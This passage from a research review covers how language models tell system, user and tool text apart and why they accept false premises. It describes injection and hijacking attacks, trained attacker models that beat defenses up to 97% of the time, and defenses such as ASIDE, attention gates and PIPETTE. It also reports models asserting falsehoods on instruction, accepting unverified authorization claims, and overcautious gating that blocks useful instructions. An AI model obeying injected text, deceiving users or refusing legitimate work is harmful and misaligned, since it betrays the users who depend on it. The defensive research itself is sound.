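When Wang and colleagues swapped the system and user text, however, the model's replies stayed largely the same. The model had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared, rather than to recognise roles. Adding swapped examples to the training data removed that shortcut and raised resistance to hijacking from 33% to 72%.

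The retrained model relied on another shortcut. When a few bland sentences of general advice came before the main instruction in the system message, its success in one test fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less harm after the main instruction. Wang and colleagues produced a similar decline by changing only the position numbers that mark each token's place in the text. They conclude that the model privileged the text nearest the start and gave the rest of the system message no more weight than the user's text. The role probes of Ye and colleagues likewise show text losing its system-like status further into the context.

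Wang and colleagues suspect that models pick up such shortcuts because tags are a weak signal. A tag appears once, at the start of a message, and the network has to carry that information to every token that follows. They tried marking every token by leaving a gap of several hundred in the position numbers between the system text and the user's text. With the original training examples, the gap raised Llama's resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt from 33% to 62%, but resistance to hijacking rose only from 33% to 37%. Training the model to give the boundary tags more weight made almost no difference. The experiments show that a model can seem to understand roles without using the tags, though the models and training sets were small, and developers who train on far more varied conversations may well avoid these particular shortcuts.

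### What training against attacks teaches

Defenses provide another kind of evidence. Each one changes something specific about a model, so its effect depends on what the model was missing.

Hierarchy training shows a model conflicting instructions and rewards it for following the one with more privilege. If models could already identify sources and lacked only the ranking, this training should nearly solve the problem. It seems to help. In tests by Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini obeyed the system's rule 40.8% and 45.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% to 29.9% for the other four models. When GPT-4o pointed out a conflict, it then obeyed the user's rule in only 0.7% of cases, although it satisfied neither rule in about half. Geng and colleagues attribute these results to OpenAI's hierarchy training, which is plausible, but OpenAI's models differ from the others in many other ways.

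The gains are much smaller against an attacker who adapts. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had trained to respect the hierarchy. The model resisted every attack in a fixed benchmark. But when the researchers trained other language models to write injections, rewarding them when gpt-oss-20b obeyed, the best of these attackers succeeded 97% of the time. A model that reliably identified tool output and refused to follow instructions in it would not have failed so often. The result is consistent with the view that the model recognised familiar attacks, and also with role confusion, since an attacker that learns by trial and error could find wording that the model mistakes for the user's.

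*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study that bears more directly on recognising attacks. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm used two automated tools to attack Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith collected 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer collected 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse, with a highest attack success rate of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the other.

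The comparison is between two trained models, so it doesn't show that the larger collection made the model worse than no training would have. The researchers used only 40 tasks, all chosen because simple attacks already worked on them in the unprotected model. The two rates amount to 19 and 11 hijacked tasks, and a standard test that treats the two results as independent gives a p-value of about 0.06. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

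The researchers attribute the difference at least partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it with new wording, so thousands of successful attacks may contain only a few ideas. This repetition greatly affects a model that learns what attacks look like. It should have much less effect on one that learns to identify sources, because telling a tool's message from a user's is the same task whatever the message contains. The result therefore suggests that this sort of training teaches models to recognise attacks rather than identify their sources.

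*AutoPI* (2026) cites a related experiment that added attacks clustered around two templates to a model's training. This raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

The Waterloo group's remedy, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. An agent can check actions against the request without remembering attacks well or accurately identifying who wrote what, so these results provide little evidence on whether it had got better at telling sources apart.

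### Marking every token

If ordinary tags are too weak a signal, a stronger one should help even a model that was never trained on attacks. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the embeddings of data tokens, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens when they enter the network. It replaces each pair of numbers (x, y) with (−y, x), which rotates the embeddings by 90 degrees. The first layer then receives different numbers for the same word depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document. Because a rotation preserves distances, words with similar meanings stay close together.

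The main measure was a separation score that Zverev had developed earlier with other colleagues. The test places an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the instruction when it appears in the instruction part and ignores it when it appears in the data part. In the earlier work, no model reliably separated instructions from data, and neither careful prompting nor fine-tuning solved the problem.

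Zverev and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters with ASIDE. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same examples with special tags and a written explanation of which part was data. ASIDE raised the separation score for every model, with gains ranging from 12.3 percentage points for Llama 2 7B to 44.1 for Mistral 7B. The average success rate of indirect injection attacks across the six models fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The success rate of direct attacks fell by about nine points on two benchmarks and barely fell on two others.

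The training data contained no attacks, so the improvement can't come from learning to recognise them. ASIDE only makes the source of the text clearer, so the improvement is also hard to explain if the model already identified sources perfectly well and obeyed the wrong one. To isolate the marker's effect, Zverev and colleagues took a model trained with ASIDE and gave the tokens of the injected instruction the embeddings used for instructions, without changing or moving any words. The model then carried out the injected instruction almost twice as often.

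In Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary tags, however, a probe could reliably separate instruction tokens from data tokens after several layers, on prompts designed so that individual words wouldn't reveal the token type. The model therefore contained information about the source, even though it was easier to hijack. Another method, which adds a learned offset to the embeddings of data tokens, made the two kinds of token perfectly separable at the start, but the separation faded in later layers to roughly the level of ordinary tags, and the method brought no consistent improvement. The signal apparently has to appear early and persist, and a model can contain information about the source without using it enough.

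When Shilov and colleagues adapted ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b, the model largely lost the ability to call tools. It completed 10% of tasks on AgentDojo and almost none on three other benchmarks. Zverev and colleagues had tested ASIDE only on single exchanges without tools, so their results may not carry over to agents.

### Controlling what attention can reach

The standard attention formula has no term for who wrote a token. Shilov and colleagues add one. The software first labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the template that holds the conversation together. Each attention head, one of the parallel attention operations within a layer, then learns a gate s between 0 and 1 for each pairing of labels:

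aᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ sᵢₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here sᵢⱼ depends only on the labels of tokens i and j. In the earlier example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the highest-scoring token is untrusted and its gate is 0.1 while the other gates are 1, the weights become 0.17, 0.61 and 0.22. The head can still use information from the untrusted token, but most of its weight goes to the trusted ones. Another head, perhaps one that copies facts out of documents, can learn to keep the gate for untrusted tokens near 1.

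Training sets only the gates, of which gpt-oss-20b has 18,432, and leaves the original network unchanged. Shilov and colleagues compared the gates with SecAlign, a strong fine-tuning method that adjusts about 38 million parameters in the same model using the same examples. Both methods train the model to prefer replies that follow the user over replies that follow an injected instruction. The table gives attack success rates for InjecAgent's fixed attacks and for the most successful attacker that Shilov and colleagues trained.

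| Model | Fixed attacks | Best trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20b with SecAlign | 0% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-20b with gates | 0% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign | 5% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with gates | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 36% |

The fixed attacks barely distinguish these models. An attacker trained against the undefended Llama succeeded only 4% of the time against the SecAlign version, but one trained against the SecAlign version itself succeeded 82% of the time. We would expect this gap if fine-tuning had taught the model to resist particular kinds of attack.

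The gated models' low rates may be partly because it is hard to train an attacker against them. An attacker that almost never succeeds gets little feedback to learn from, and the strongest attacks on both gated models came from attackers trained against SecAlign. Attackers with full access to the network eventually succeeded, but they needed about three times as much computation to hijack gpt-oss-20b in half of the test cases with the gates as without them.

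SecAlign also had side effects that resemble the position shortcut. Shilov and colleagues gave models a worked example followed by a new arithmetic problem. The Llama version of SecAlign solved 2.0% of the new problems, compared with 93.7% for the original model and 93.2% for the gated model. The SecAlign model often answered the worked example and ignored the real question. In conversations with several separate tasks, it sometimes continued an earlier task or treated a later instruction as material for the earlier one. Shilov and colleagues argue that the gates, with so few parameters to adjust, had less opportunity to learn an unintended rule from narrow training data.

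Shilov and colleagues repeated the role-probe tests on gpt-oss-20b to see whether the gates affected role confusion. With the gates, the probes identified tool output correctly far more often, and injected instructions got lower user scores. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' account, because the model with less role confusion was also harder to hijack. But Shilov and colleagues trained new probes for the gated model, with tool text already labelled as untrusted, so the probes could have learned to detect the gates' effects on the hidden states. A gate also reduces the influence of untrusted text directly, so it could stop the model from following injected instructions without reducing role confusion.

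Another of their tests measured resisting an attack separately from recognising one. They asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise emails, some of which contained instructions to send a message, and to report any such instructions. Without gates, the model sent the message 0.86% of the time and reported the instruction 11.03% of the time. With gates, those rates fell to 0.37% and 3.11%. With only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text, the model obeyed 0.32% of the injected instructions and reported 28.20%. The rates of obedience are all so low that the differences between them mean little, but reporting differed ninefold between the two gated versions while obedience barely changed, so recognising an attack is evidently not the only way to resist it.

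The gates work only if someone has already decided which text to trust. A mail program can label every email as untrusted, but no fixed label suits a project's README, because the user of a coding assistant may want the assistant to follow it. On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which some external instructions are helpful, the gates cut the share of tasks that Llama completed from 33.7% to 18.3%, possibly because of over-caution about useful instructions.

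## How the wording and usefulness of a false premise affect its acceptance

Whether a model objects to a false premise, such as the wrong date in the question about 12 May, depends partly on how plausible the premise is, how the user words it, and whether the model can use it to produce an answer. Labelling every token by source could show a model that the question came from the user, but not that the date was wrong.

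### Presupposition and accommodation

A presupposition is a claim that an utterance takes for granted. "Dana regrets moving the meeting" asserts that Dana feels regret and presupposes that Dana moved the meeting. To test for a presupposition, linguists negate the sentence or turn it into a question. "Dana doesn't regret moving the meeting" and "Does Dana regret moving the meeting?" no longer assert any regret, but both still presuppose the move. Words and constructions that introduce presuppositions, called triggers, include verbs such as "regret" and "know", verbs of change such as "stop", and time clauses such as "after Dana moved the meeting".

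A speaker can also use a presupposition to convey something new. Someone who says "I have to take my dog to the vet" presupposes having a dog, and a listener who didn't know about the dog will rarely object. The philosopher David Lewis explained why in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). He compared conversation to baseball and argued that a conversation also has a running score, which includes whatever the speakers currently take for granted. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, because the count doesn't change to four to make the walk correct. The score of a conversation does adjust. If a remark makes sense only when the speakers take some claim for granted, they start taking it for granted, other things being equal and within limits. Lewis called this accommodation.

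Listeners go along with what a speaker presupposes because it is usually the easiest way to cooperate. If someone mentions taking their dog to the vet, they know whether they have a dog, and checking would take longer than it is worth. A listener may also let a claim stand for the sake of the conversation without believing it. Plausibility is one of the limits, so people are less ready to go along with a speaker who mentions taking their penguin to the vet.

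The same reasons apply to a model and its user. The user may also want to explore a hypothetical case, and the model can ask the user if something seems wrong. The author of a retrieved document isn't in the conversation to answer questions, and may be an attacker. The model still has to follow the document's presuppositions to understand it. If Dana's email says that the projector has broken again, the model learns that, according to Dana, it had broken before. But the model should weigh this as evidence, not treat it as something that it and the user have agreed on.

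### How often recent models object

BullshitBench, a benchmark by Peter Gostev, contains 100 questions that use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics but make no sense. Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. Partial recognition means the reply mentions a problem but works with the premise anyway. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, reports rates of clear pushback from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro reached 48%, and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 37%. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted such prompts at least half the time until late 2025.

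These scores partly reflect how a model phrases its objection. *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique, argues that the benchmark rewards flat refusal, so its scores measure style of reply as well as the ability to detect nonsense. A model that points out the problem and then tries to answer what the user might have meant can lose credit. The critique also reports that a model's agreement with any top scorer correlates with its own score at above 0.95. This correlation is weaker evidence, because agreeing with a model that pushes back 91% of the time is almost the same as pushing back often. Another weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the top scorer, is one of the three judges.

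Nonsense questions are also an unusual kind of false premise, because they would make no sense whatever the facts were. In Anthropic's own test of false premises, Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of them, Opus 4.6 rejected 76.0% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 rejected 56.7%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results. All these models date from April 2026 or earlier. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, from September, has sections on factual errors and on honesty under pressure but none on false premises.

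### Plausibility and wording

In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) systematically varied the features of a premise to test which ones make it hard to catch, something a benchmark score doesn't show. They wrote 1,104 questions in German, each presupposing that a party leader had done something at a rival party's conference. One asked whether the audience had not applauded after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, gave a speech at the Christian Democrats' conference. The questions combined 23 presupposition triggers with three kinds of sentence (a plain question, a negated one, and one with a word like "possibly"), likely and unlikely activities, and eight pairings of parties. Three models answered each question three times, and annotators judged whether each reply rejected the presupposition, went along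 with it or left the matter unclear.

GPT-4o rejected 84.1% of the presuppositions and accommodated 10.0%. Llama 3 8B rejected 15.6% and accommodated 50.0%. Mistral 7B accommodated 91.5%. These models are now old, but the differences between conditions are still informative.

Plausibility had the most consistent effect. GPT-4o accommodated 18.1% of the presuppositions about likely activities, such as giving a speech, but only 1.9% of those about unlikely ones, such as a magic show. For Llama, the figures were 57.5% and 42.6%. GPT-4o accommodated 19.6% of the questions that paired the Social Democrats with the Left party, compared with 4.1% of those that paired the Christian Democrats with the right-wing AfD. The difference fits this pattern if a visit between politically closer parties seems more plausible.

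The type of presupposition trigger mattered less. GPT-4o's rate of accepting false presuppositions ranged from 4.2% for quantifiers to 13.8% for verbs like "regret", but trigger type had almost no reliable effect of its own when Sieker and colleagues analysed all the factors together. The kind of sentence mattered only for Llama, which rejected 20.5% of presuppositions in plain questions and 9.4% in questions with a word like "possibly".

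A model can reject a magic show as absurd without knowing anything about the conference. To reject the speech, it has to know what happened there or guess that the speech didn't happen because it would have been unusual. The experiment therefore measures both knowledge and the ability to judge what is likely. This makes the results less reassuring for ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong meeting date, because 12 May is just as plausible as 14 May.

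Sieker and colleagues presupposed every false claim, so they couldn't compare presupposing a claim with stating it outright. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, made that comparison among many others. They took 3,462 facts, replaced the correct answer in each with a wrong one, and expressed the false claim in 19 ways. For example, a model might read "The capital of France is definitely London", "My brother believes the capital of France is London" or "Remember that London is the capital of France". It then had to say whether London was the capital and, separately, whether Paris was. The researchers counted only facts that the model answered correctly about when it saw no such statement.

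If C is the number of cases in which both answers agree with the false statement, and M the number in which both agree with the model's original knowledge, the context-following rate is

C / (C + M)

Du and colleagues ranked the 19 forms by this rate within each of 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and tested which forms ranked consistently high or low. Commands ("Remember that..."), appeals to authority, emotional appeals, formal language, suppositions and sentences addressed to a child ranked high. Counterfactuals, reports of someone else's belief, rhetorical questions and expressions of weak certainty ranked low. Adding "might" made a claim less persuasive, but adding "definitely" didn't consistently make it more persuasive. Because the test used ranks, it shows that these effects are consistent but doesn't measure their size.

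Du and colleagues reported fewer effects in the ACL conference version, which gave earlier results from the same design. In its main test, commands, emotional appeals and appeals to authority were more persuasive, and weak certainty was less persuasive. These four effects are the most secure because they appear in both versions.

Studies with people have often found presuppositions more persuasive than assertions, but here claims in the background of a sentence were neither consistently more nor consistently less persuasive than average. The presupposition category was broad, though, and included phrases set off by commas, as in "The capital of France, London, contains Buckingham Palace". Some of the other categories also contained presuppositions. "Remember that London is the capital of France" is a command, but "remember" presupposes the claim, just as "regret" does. The command's high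 ranking could come from the presupposition, the command form, or both.

Some of these differences are also reasonable. A user who writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether London is the capital may want the answer "yes". A user who writes about what would be true if Berlin weren't the capital of Germany hasn't claimed anything about the actual capital of France. When models follow suppositions more often than counterfactuals, they may be responding correctly to what the user said.

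### When models check a claim that nobody asked them to check

Models sometimes make the opposite mistake and correct a claim when the user only wanted it acknowledged. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true, but the models' accuracy was on average 28 percentage points lower when X was false.

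The gap depended on the verb. It was largest with "I vaguely remember" (50 points) and "I am certain" (49), which express opposite degrees of certainty. It reversed with "I seriously doubt", where the models did about 14 points worse when X was true. This is what we would expect if a model answers whether the user is right instead of what the user thinks, because a user is wrong to believe a falsehood or to doubt a truth.

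The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In a sample of 9,000 replies, 42.9% checked whether X was true. When X was false, those replies gave the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. To test whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim told the model, in an added sentence, that its job was not fact-checking. Accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for verbs such as "believe" and "think", and from 33.4% to 62.0% for "vaguely remember". When they instead told the model to check the facts first, accuracy for "believe" and similar verbs fell to 37.2%.

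In Llama 3.1 8B, Nguyen and Salim also subtracted 2 from every attention score between a token of the answer and a token of the claim, which cut the claim's weight relative to other tokens to about 14% (e⁻²) of what it was. The model then confirmed false beliefs 71% of the time instead of 59%, while its accuracy at judging the same kind of claim false fell only from 83% to 80%. Of the other nine models, one got worse and the rest gained little or nothing.

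These models therefore often check claims without being told to. In "Do I believe that X?", X takes up most of the question, and the model seems to check whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. In "Which room do I go to on 12 May?", the date is only a detail in a question about rooms. This difference may help explain why models over-correct in the first case and under-correct in the second, but the studies used different models and tasks, and none tested the same false claims in both forms of question.

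### Premises that a model can use

Madiraju (2026) proposes in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* that a model tends to check a premise when it lacks the information to answer, but not when the premise lets it produce an answer. If a model reads a passage about the Normans and is asked how many settlements they controlled, it replies that the passage doesn't give the number. If the question instead begins "given that the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants" and asks for the total population, the model answers 4,800, even though the passage still doesn't give the number of settlements.

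In the main experiment, Madiraju took school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset and added a premise to each that the problem neither supported nor contradicted. The premises were therefore unsupported but not necessarily false. Half were usable, meaning that they supplied a quantity to calculate with, and half were inert. Each premise concerned either a person in the problem or somebody who didn't appear in it. Four models each answered all 600 items, 150 for each of the four combinations.

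One test problem implied that Jones had 14 items but didn't mention money. With the inert premise, the question was "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?" The model replied that the total could not be determined because the problem contained no financial information. With the usable premise, the question began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3". The model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42, without commenting on the source of the price. The original problem lacked a price in both cases, and the model's first reply showed that it could detect this.

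Madiraju used text patterns to score whether each reply flagged the question as unanswerable and, separately, whether it gave an answer, so a reply could do both or neither.

| Model | Person in the problem | Flagged, inert | Flagged, usable | Answered, inert | Answered, usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | Yes | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | No | 86.7% | 64.0% | 29.3% | 51.3% |
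| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 69.3% | 55.3% | 28.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 90.7% | 79.3% | 18.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Yes | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | No | 92.0% | 84.0% | 23.3% | 38.7% |

When the false premise was made usable, models flagged it 8 to 30 percentage points less often and answered 9 to 37 points more often. All 16 differences remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Flagging also dropped in the larger model of each family, but by less than in the smaller one.

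The scoring is less reliable than the statistics. Madiraju checked 40 replies by hand and found that the original scoring rule had missed many answers. It had missed them in 21.3% of the items with usable premises and 4.0% of those with inert ones. Correcting this made the effect larger, but 40 replies are too few to rule out other errors.

Models questioned usable premises more often than the Jones example suggests, flagging the majority of them in seven of the table's eight rows. For Gemma-4-26B with a person from the problem, the rates of flagging and answering add up to 127.4%, so the model did both in at least 27.4% of its replies. In more than half of the replies where it gave an answer, it therefore also noted that the question was unanswerable as it stood. The best available reply may be one of this kind, in which the model points out that the problem gives no price but adds that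 the total would be $42 at $3 each.

In one of two further experiments, the question either asked for the missing fact or asserted it as a premise. On arithmetic problems, asserting the fact reduced flagging in all three models tested, from 86.7% to 48.7% for Gemma-4-E2B. On passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, Gemma's rate fell from 94.7% to 52.7%, but the rates rose slightly for Qwen2.5-3B (98.0% to 100%) and Qwen2.5-7B (94.0% to 96.7%). Madiraju treats the Qwen results as uninformative because the rates were already near the maximum. But a high starting rate would hide an increase, not the decrease that the theory predicts. The Qwen results are better read as evidence that the effect depends on both the model and the material.

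The other experiment deleted a number from the model's reasoning partway through a calculation or replaced it with a wrong one. Gemma-4-E2B reached the correct answer less often with a wrong number than with a missing one. Its accuracy was 41.6% with a missing number and 18.6% with a wrong one when the change came early in the reasoning, 77.5% and 22.5% in the middle, and 97.9% and 34.5% near the end. The model flagged the wrong number only 34% of the time, even though it could have checked it against the problem.

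### Whether using the premise is a mistake

A model that answers $42 may be reasoning well. People use "given that" to introduce an assumption they want the listener to adopt, and the total is $42 if each item sells for $3. A cooperative listener would accept that price. Jones's birthplace is just as easy to accept, but it doesn't help the listener calculate a total.

Usability and answerability always changed together in the main experiment. A reasoner who accepts whatever the user stipulates would flag every inert premise and no usable one. Madiraju found the same kind of difference, but a smaller one. The experiment can't show that the models failed a check, because nobody had told them to reject premises from the question. Madiraju acknowledges this and claims only that whether a model checks depends on whether it has something usable.

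Some other results are harder to defend as conditional reasoning. When answering questions about a passage, models sometimes wrote that the passage stated the invented premise, which is false even if the user stipulated that premise. The altered calculations also contained wrong numbers that no user had stipulated. But the misattributions are examples without a reported rate, and the altered calculations involved only the smallest Gemma model.

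A direct test would repeat the Jones questions with an instruction to answer only from the problem and reject any premise it doesn't support. If the models had been reasoning conditionally, they should now flag the $3 price about as often as the birthplace. If they still accepted the price more often, they would be failing to check the premise as instructed. Madiraju names this control and premises that contradict the source as the most important next steps. For example, the problem could say that each item costs $5 while the question assumes $3. It would also help to score "if each costs $3, the total is $42" separately from a plain "$42", and to move the premise from the user's question into a retrieved document, whose author has no authority to set assumptions.

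Madiraju tried one prompt that encouraged checking, which told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject before responding. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and correct rejection of contradictory questions fell from 30% to 5%. The extra task may have been too much for a very small model. The result shows that an instruction to check does not always help, but it is weak evidence about larger models or better prompts.

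Models also behaved differently when they judged someone else's work. Madiraju gave the same four models worked solutions and asked whether the answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a necessary step, and some contained an invented supporting fact. The models accepted solutions with a missing step between 78.0% and 98.7% of the time, which can be reasonable if the reader can infer the step. The three smaller models treated invented facts and missing steps alike, although Madiraju had expected more leniency towards invented facts. One of the three, Qwen2.5-3B, approved almost everything.

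The largest judge, Gemma-4-26B, caught invented facts more often than missing steps, the reverse of the predicted pattern. It rejected 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact, 4.7% of those with a missing step and 2.0% of the intact ones, so it still missed most of the invented facts. This may be because a judge doesn't need the invented fact to complete its task, whereas a model answering the Jones question can't give a total without the price.

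### Training that rewards agreement

Another proposed cause is sycophancy, a learned tendency to agree with the user. Developers train chatbots partly by having people compare replies, then making the preferred kind more likely. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the model will learn to agree, and so may accept a user's false premise instead of correcting it. Both Madiraju and Nguyen and Salim cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) on this tendency.

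Models can accept false claims without any training in agreement, so that training may not be the main cause. Du and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. In most pairs, the base model accepted false claims at least as often. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose context-following rate was 18.1 points higher after instruction training. A base model may accept a false claim because a text that has called London the capital of France is likely to go on doing so. The comparison doesn't rule out sycophancy as a cause, because instruction training changes many things at once. It could make models more agreeable and also better at relying on facts they have already learned, with the second effect usually larger.

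Nguyen and Salim's results also fit poorly with a simple version of the theory. If a model's strongest tendency were to agree, it would answer "yes" to a user who asks "Do I believe that X?", since that answer is both agreeable and correct. But the models often said "no" because X was false.

In Madiraju's experiment, the user asserts the birthplace and the price with equal confidence, so a tendency to agree with the user doesn't by itself explain why models treated them differently. A tendency to produce an answer whenever possible would explain it better. Arena offers a similar explanation for BullshitBench, where extended reasoning lowered the scores of several model families. It suggests that training a model to solve problems may teach it to work harder on an answer without checking whether the question deserves one. The two tendencies could have the same origin in training, since people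 may reward helpful-looking answers as well as agreement. But a model that tends to agree should accept a premise more readily when the user clearly believes it, while a model that tends to answer should accept a usable premise from any source, including a web page.

Developers can change this behavior, whatever its exact cause. On BullshitBench, the rate of clear pushback rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Sonnet 4.6, while much larger models from other companies scored below 20%. Arena concludes that specific training choices matter more than scale, but doesn't identify which ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but cautions about "wet blanket" responses, so developers evidently have to watch for the opposite fault too.

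A model may also go along with a claim it knows is false. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 obeyed more often than other recent Claude models when a system prompt told it to assert a falsehood it judged fairly harmless. Mythos 5.1 also accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A model that accepts such an unsupported premise may then carry out instructions it would otherwise have refused.

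## How models weigh the text in front of them against what they learned in training

To catch a false premise, a model often has to use a fact it learned in training. Training stores such facts in the model's weights, the numbers that define the network. A document or question in the context can contradict these facts, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict. The confusion over Dana's meeting is instead a conflict between two parts of the context, because no model learned the meeting's date in training.

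### How a small push can reverse an answer

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can continue with "Apple", which it learned in training, or "Google", which appears in the prompt.

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so apart from a rescaling step, a word's final score s is a sum of contributions from all the network's components:

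s(word) = c₁(word) + c₂(word) + c₃(word) + …

If "Apple" and "Google" are the only candidates, the probability of "Apple" is

P(Apple) = exp(s(Apple)) / (exp(s(Apple)) + exp(s(Google)))

The scores in this table are invented to show how the sum works.

| Contributions included | Apple | Google | P(Apple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | 5 | 3 | 88% |
| Stored knowledge and copying from the context | 5 | 6 | 27% |
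| The same, with some suppression of the copied word | 5 | 4 | 73% |

Copying adds three points to "Google", which is enough to reverse the answer. The score for "Apple" doesn't change, so a model can give the wrong answer while its stored knowledge is intact. A network may learn to compare the two claims and decide which is true, but it can add the scores and produce a fluent answer without doing so.

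### Heads that copy and heads that recall

Several studies have tried to trace these contributions to particular attention heads. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) identified "memory heads", which favour the remembered answer, and "in-context heads", which favour the one in the prompt. Turning down a single memory head switched more than 80% of the model's answers to the one in the prompt, and the model never gave the remembered answer. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) locates the conflict at the point where the network combines information from the two kinds of head.

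Ortu and colleagues measured how much each component raised the score of each answer. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, the false answer beat the true one in 96% of 10,000 prompts. Most of the competition took place in the later layers, and attention contributed more to it than the parts of each layer that process tokens individually. Several heads read "Google" in the first sentence and raised its score. The two heads that most favoured "Apple" also read "Google", but they lowered its score, as in the last row of the table, and barely raised the score of "Apple".

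Disabling those two heads cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in the larger Pythia 6.9B raised that model's share of true answers from 30% to 50%.

These prompts begin with "Redefine", so "Google" is arguably the correct continuation. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a network resolves a conflict between the prompt and its training than of how often it makes a mistake.

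Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings on both models but found that they depended heavily on the prompts. When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the true answer 49.8% of the time instead of 5%, without any change to its heads. Much of the original effect evidently came from completing a repeated sentence. Strengthening the two heads worked best on topics where many prompts asked who made a product whose name contains the answer, such as "Microsoft Office 2007". On most other topics, the model still usually gave the false answer.

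Dotsinski and colleagues found that heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Disabling the strongest copying head, or strengthening the two strongest recall heads, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Copying and recall may be spread over more heads in that model, or the method of measuring contributions may miss some of them.

The labels "memory head" and "context head" may not describe stable roles. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared bare false sentences with coherent paragraphs supporting the same falsehood. They took the four heads in Gemma 2B whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after a bare sentence. For two of those heads, removal lowered that probability after a coherent paragraph. Removing one of the two raised the probability by 13 percentage points after a bare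 sentence and lowered it by 17 after a coherent paragraph. A head's contribution depends on the hidden states it receives, which change with the prompt.

The effects of adjusting several heads don't simply add up. With a coherent false paragraph in the context, the probability of the true answer was 3%. Adjusting the most helpful component raised it to 12%, and adjusting the top three raised it to 24%, but adjusting the top ten raised it only to 14%. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model twice and using the heads' outputs from the first run to adjust the second.

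Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, changed hidden states instead of individual heads. They averaged the hidden states from passages relevant to a question and from irrelevant ones, then pushed the model along the difference between the two averages. In three models with one or two billion parameters, a small push at any of several places in the input could make the model copy from its context. A push that restored recall from training had to be ten times as large, worked only at the tokens of the false answer, and tended to make the output less fluent.

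Farahani and colleagues conclude that it is easier to get models to copy from the context than to recall what they learned in training. But their prompt told the models to copy the answer from the context, and to use their own knowledge only if the answer was absent or unclear. Some of the difference may come from that instruction.

### False premise heads

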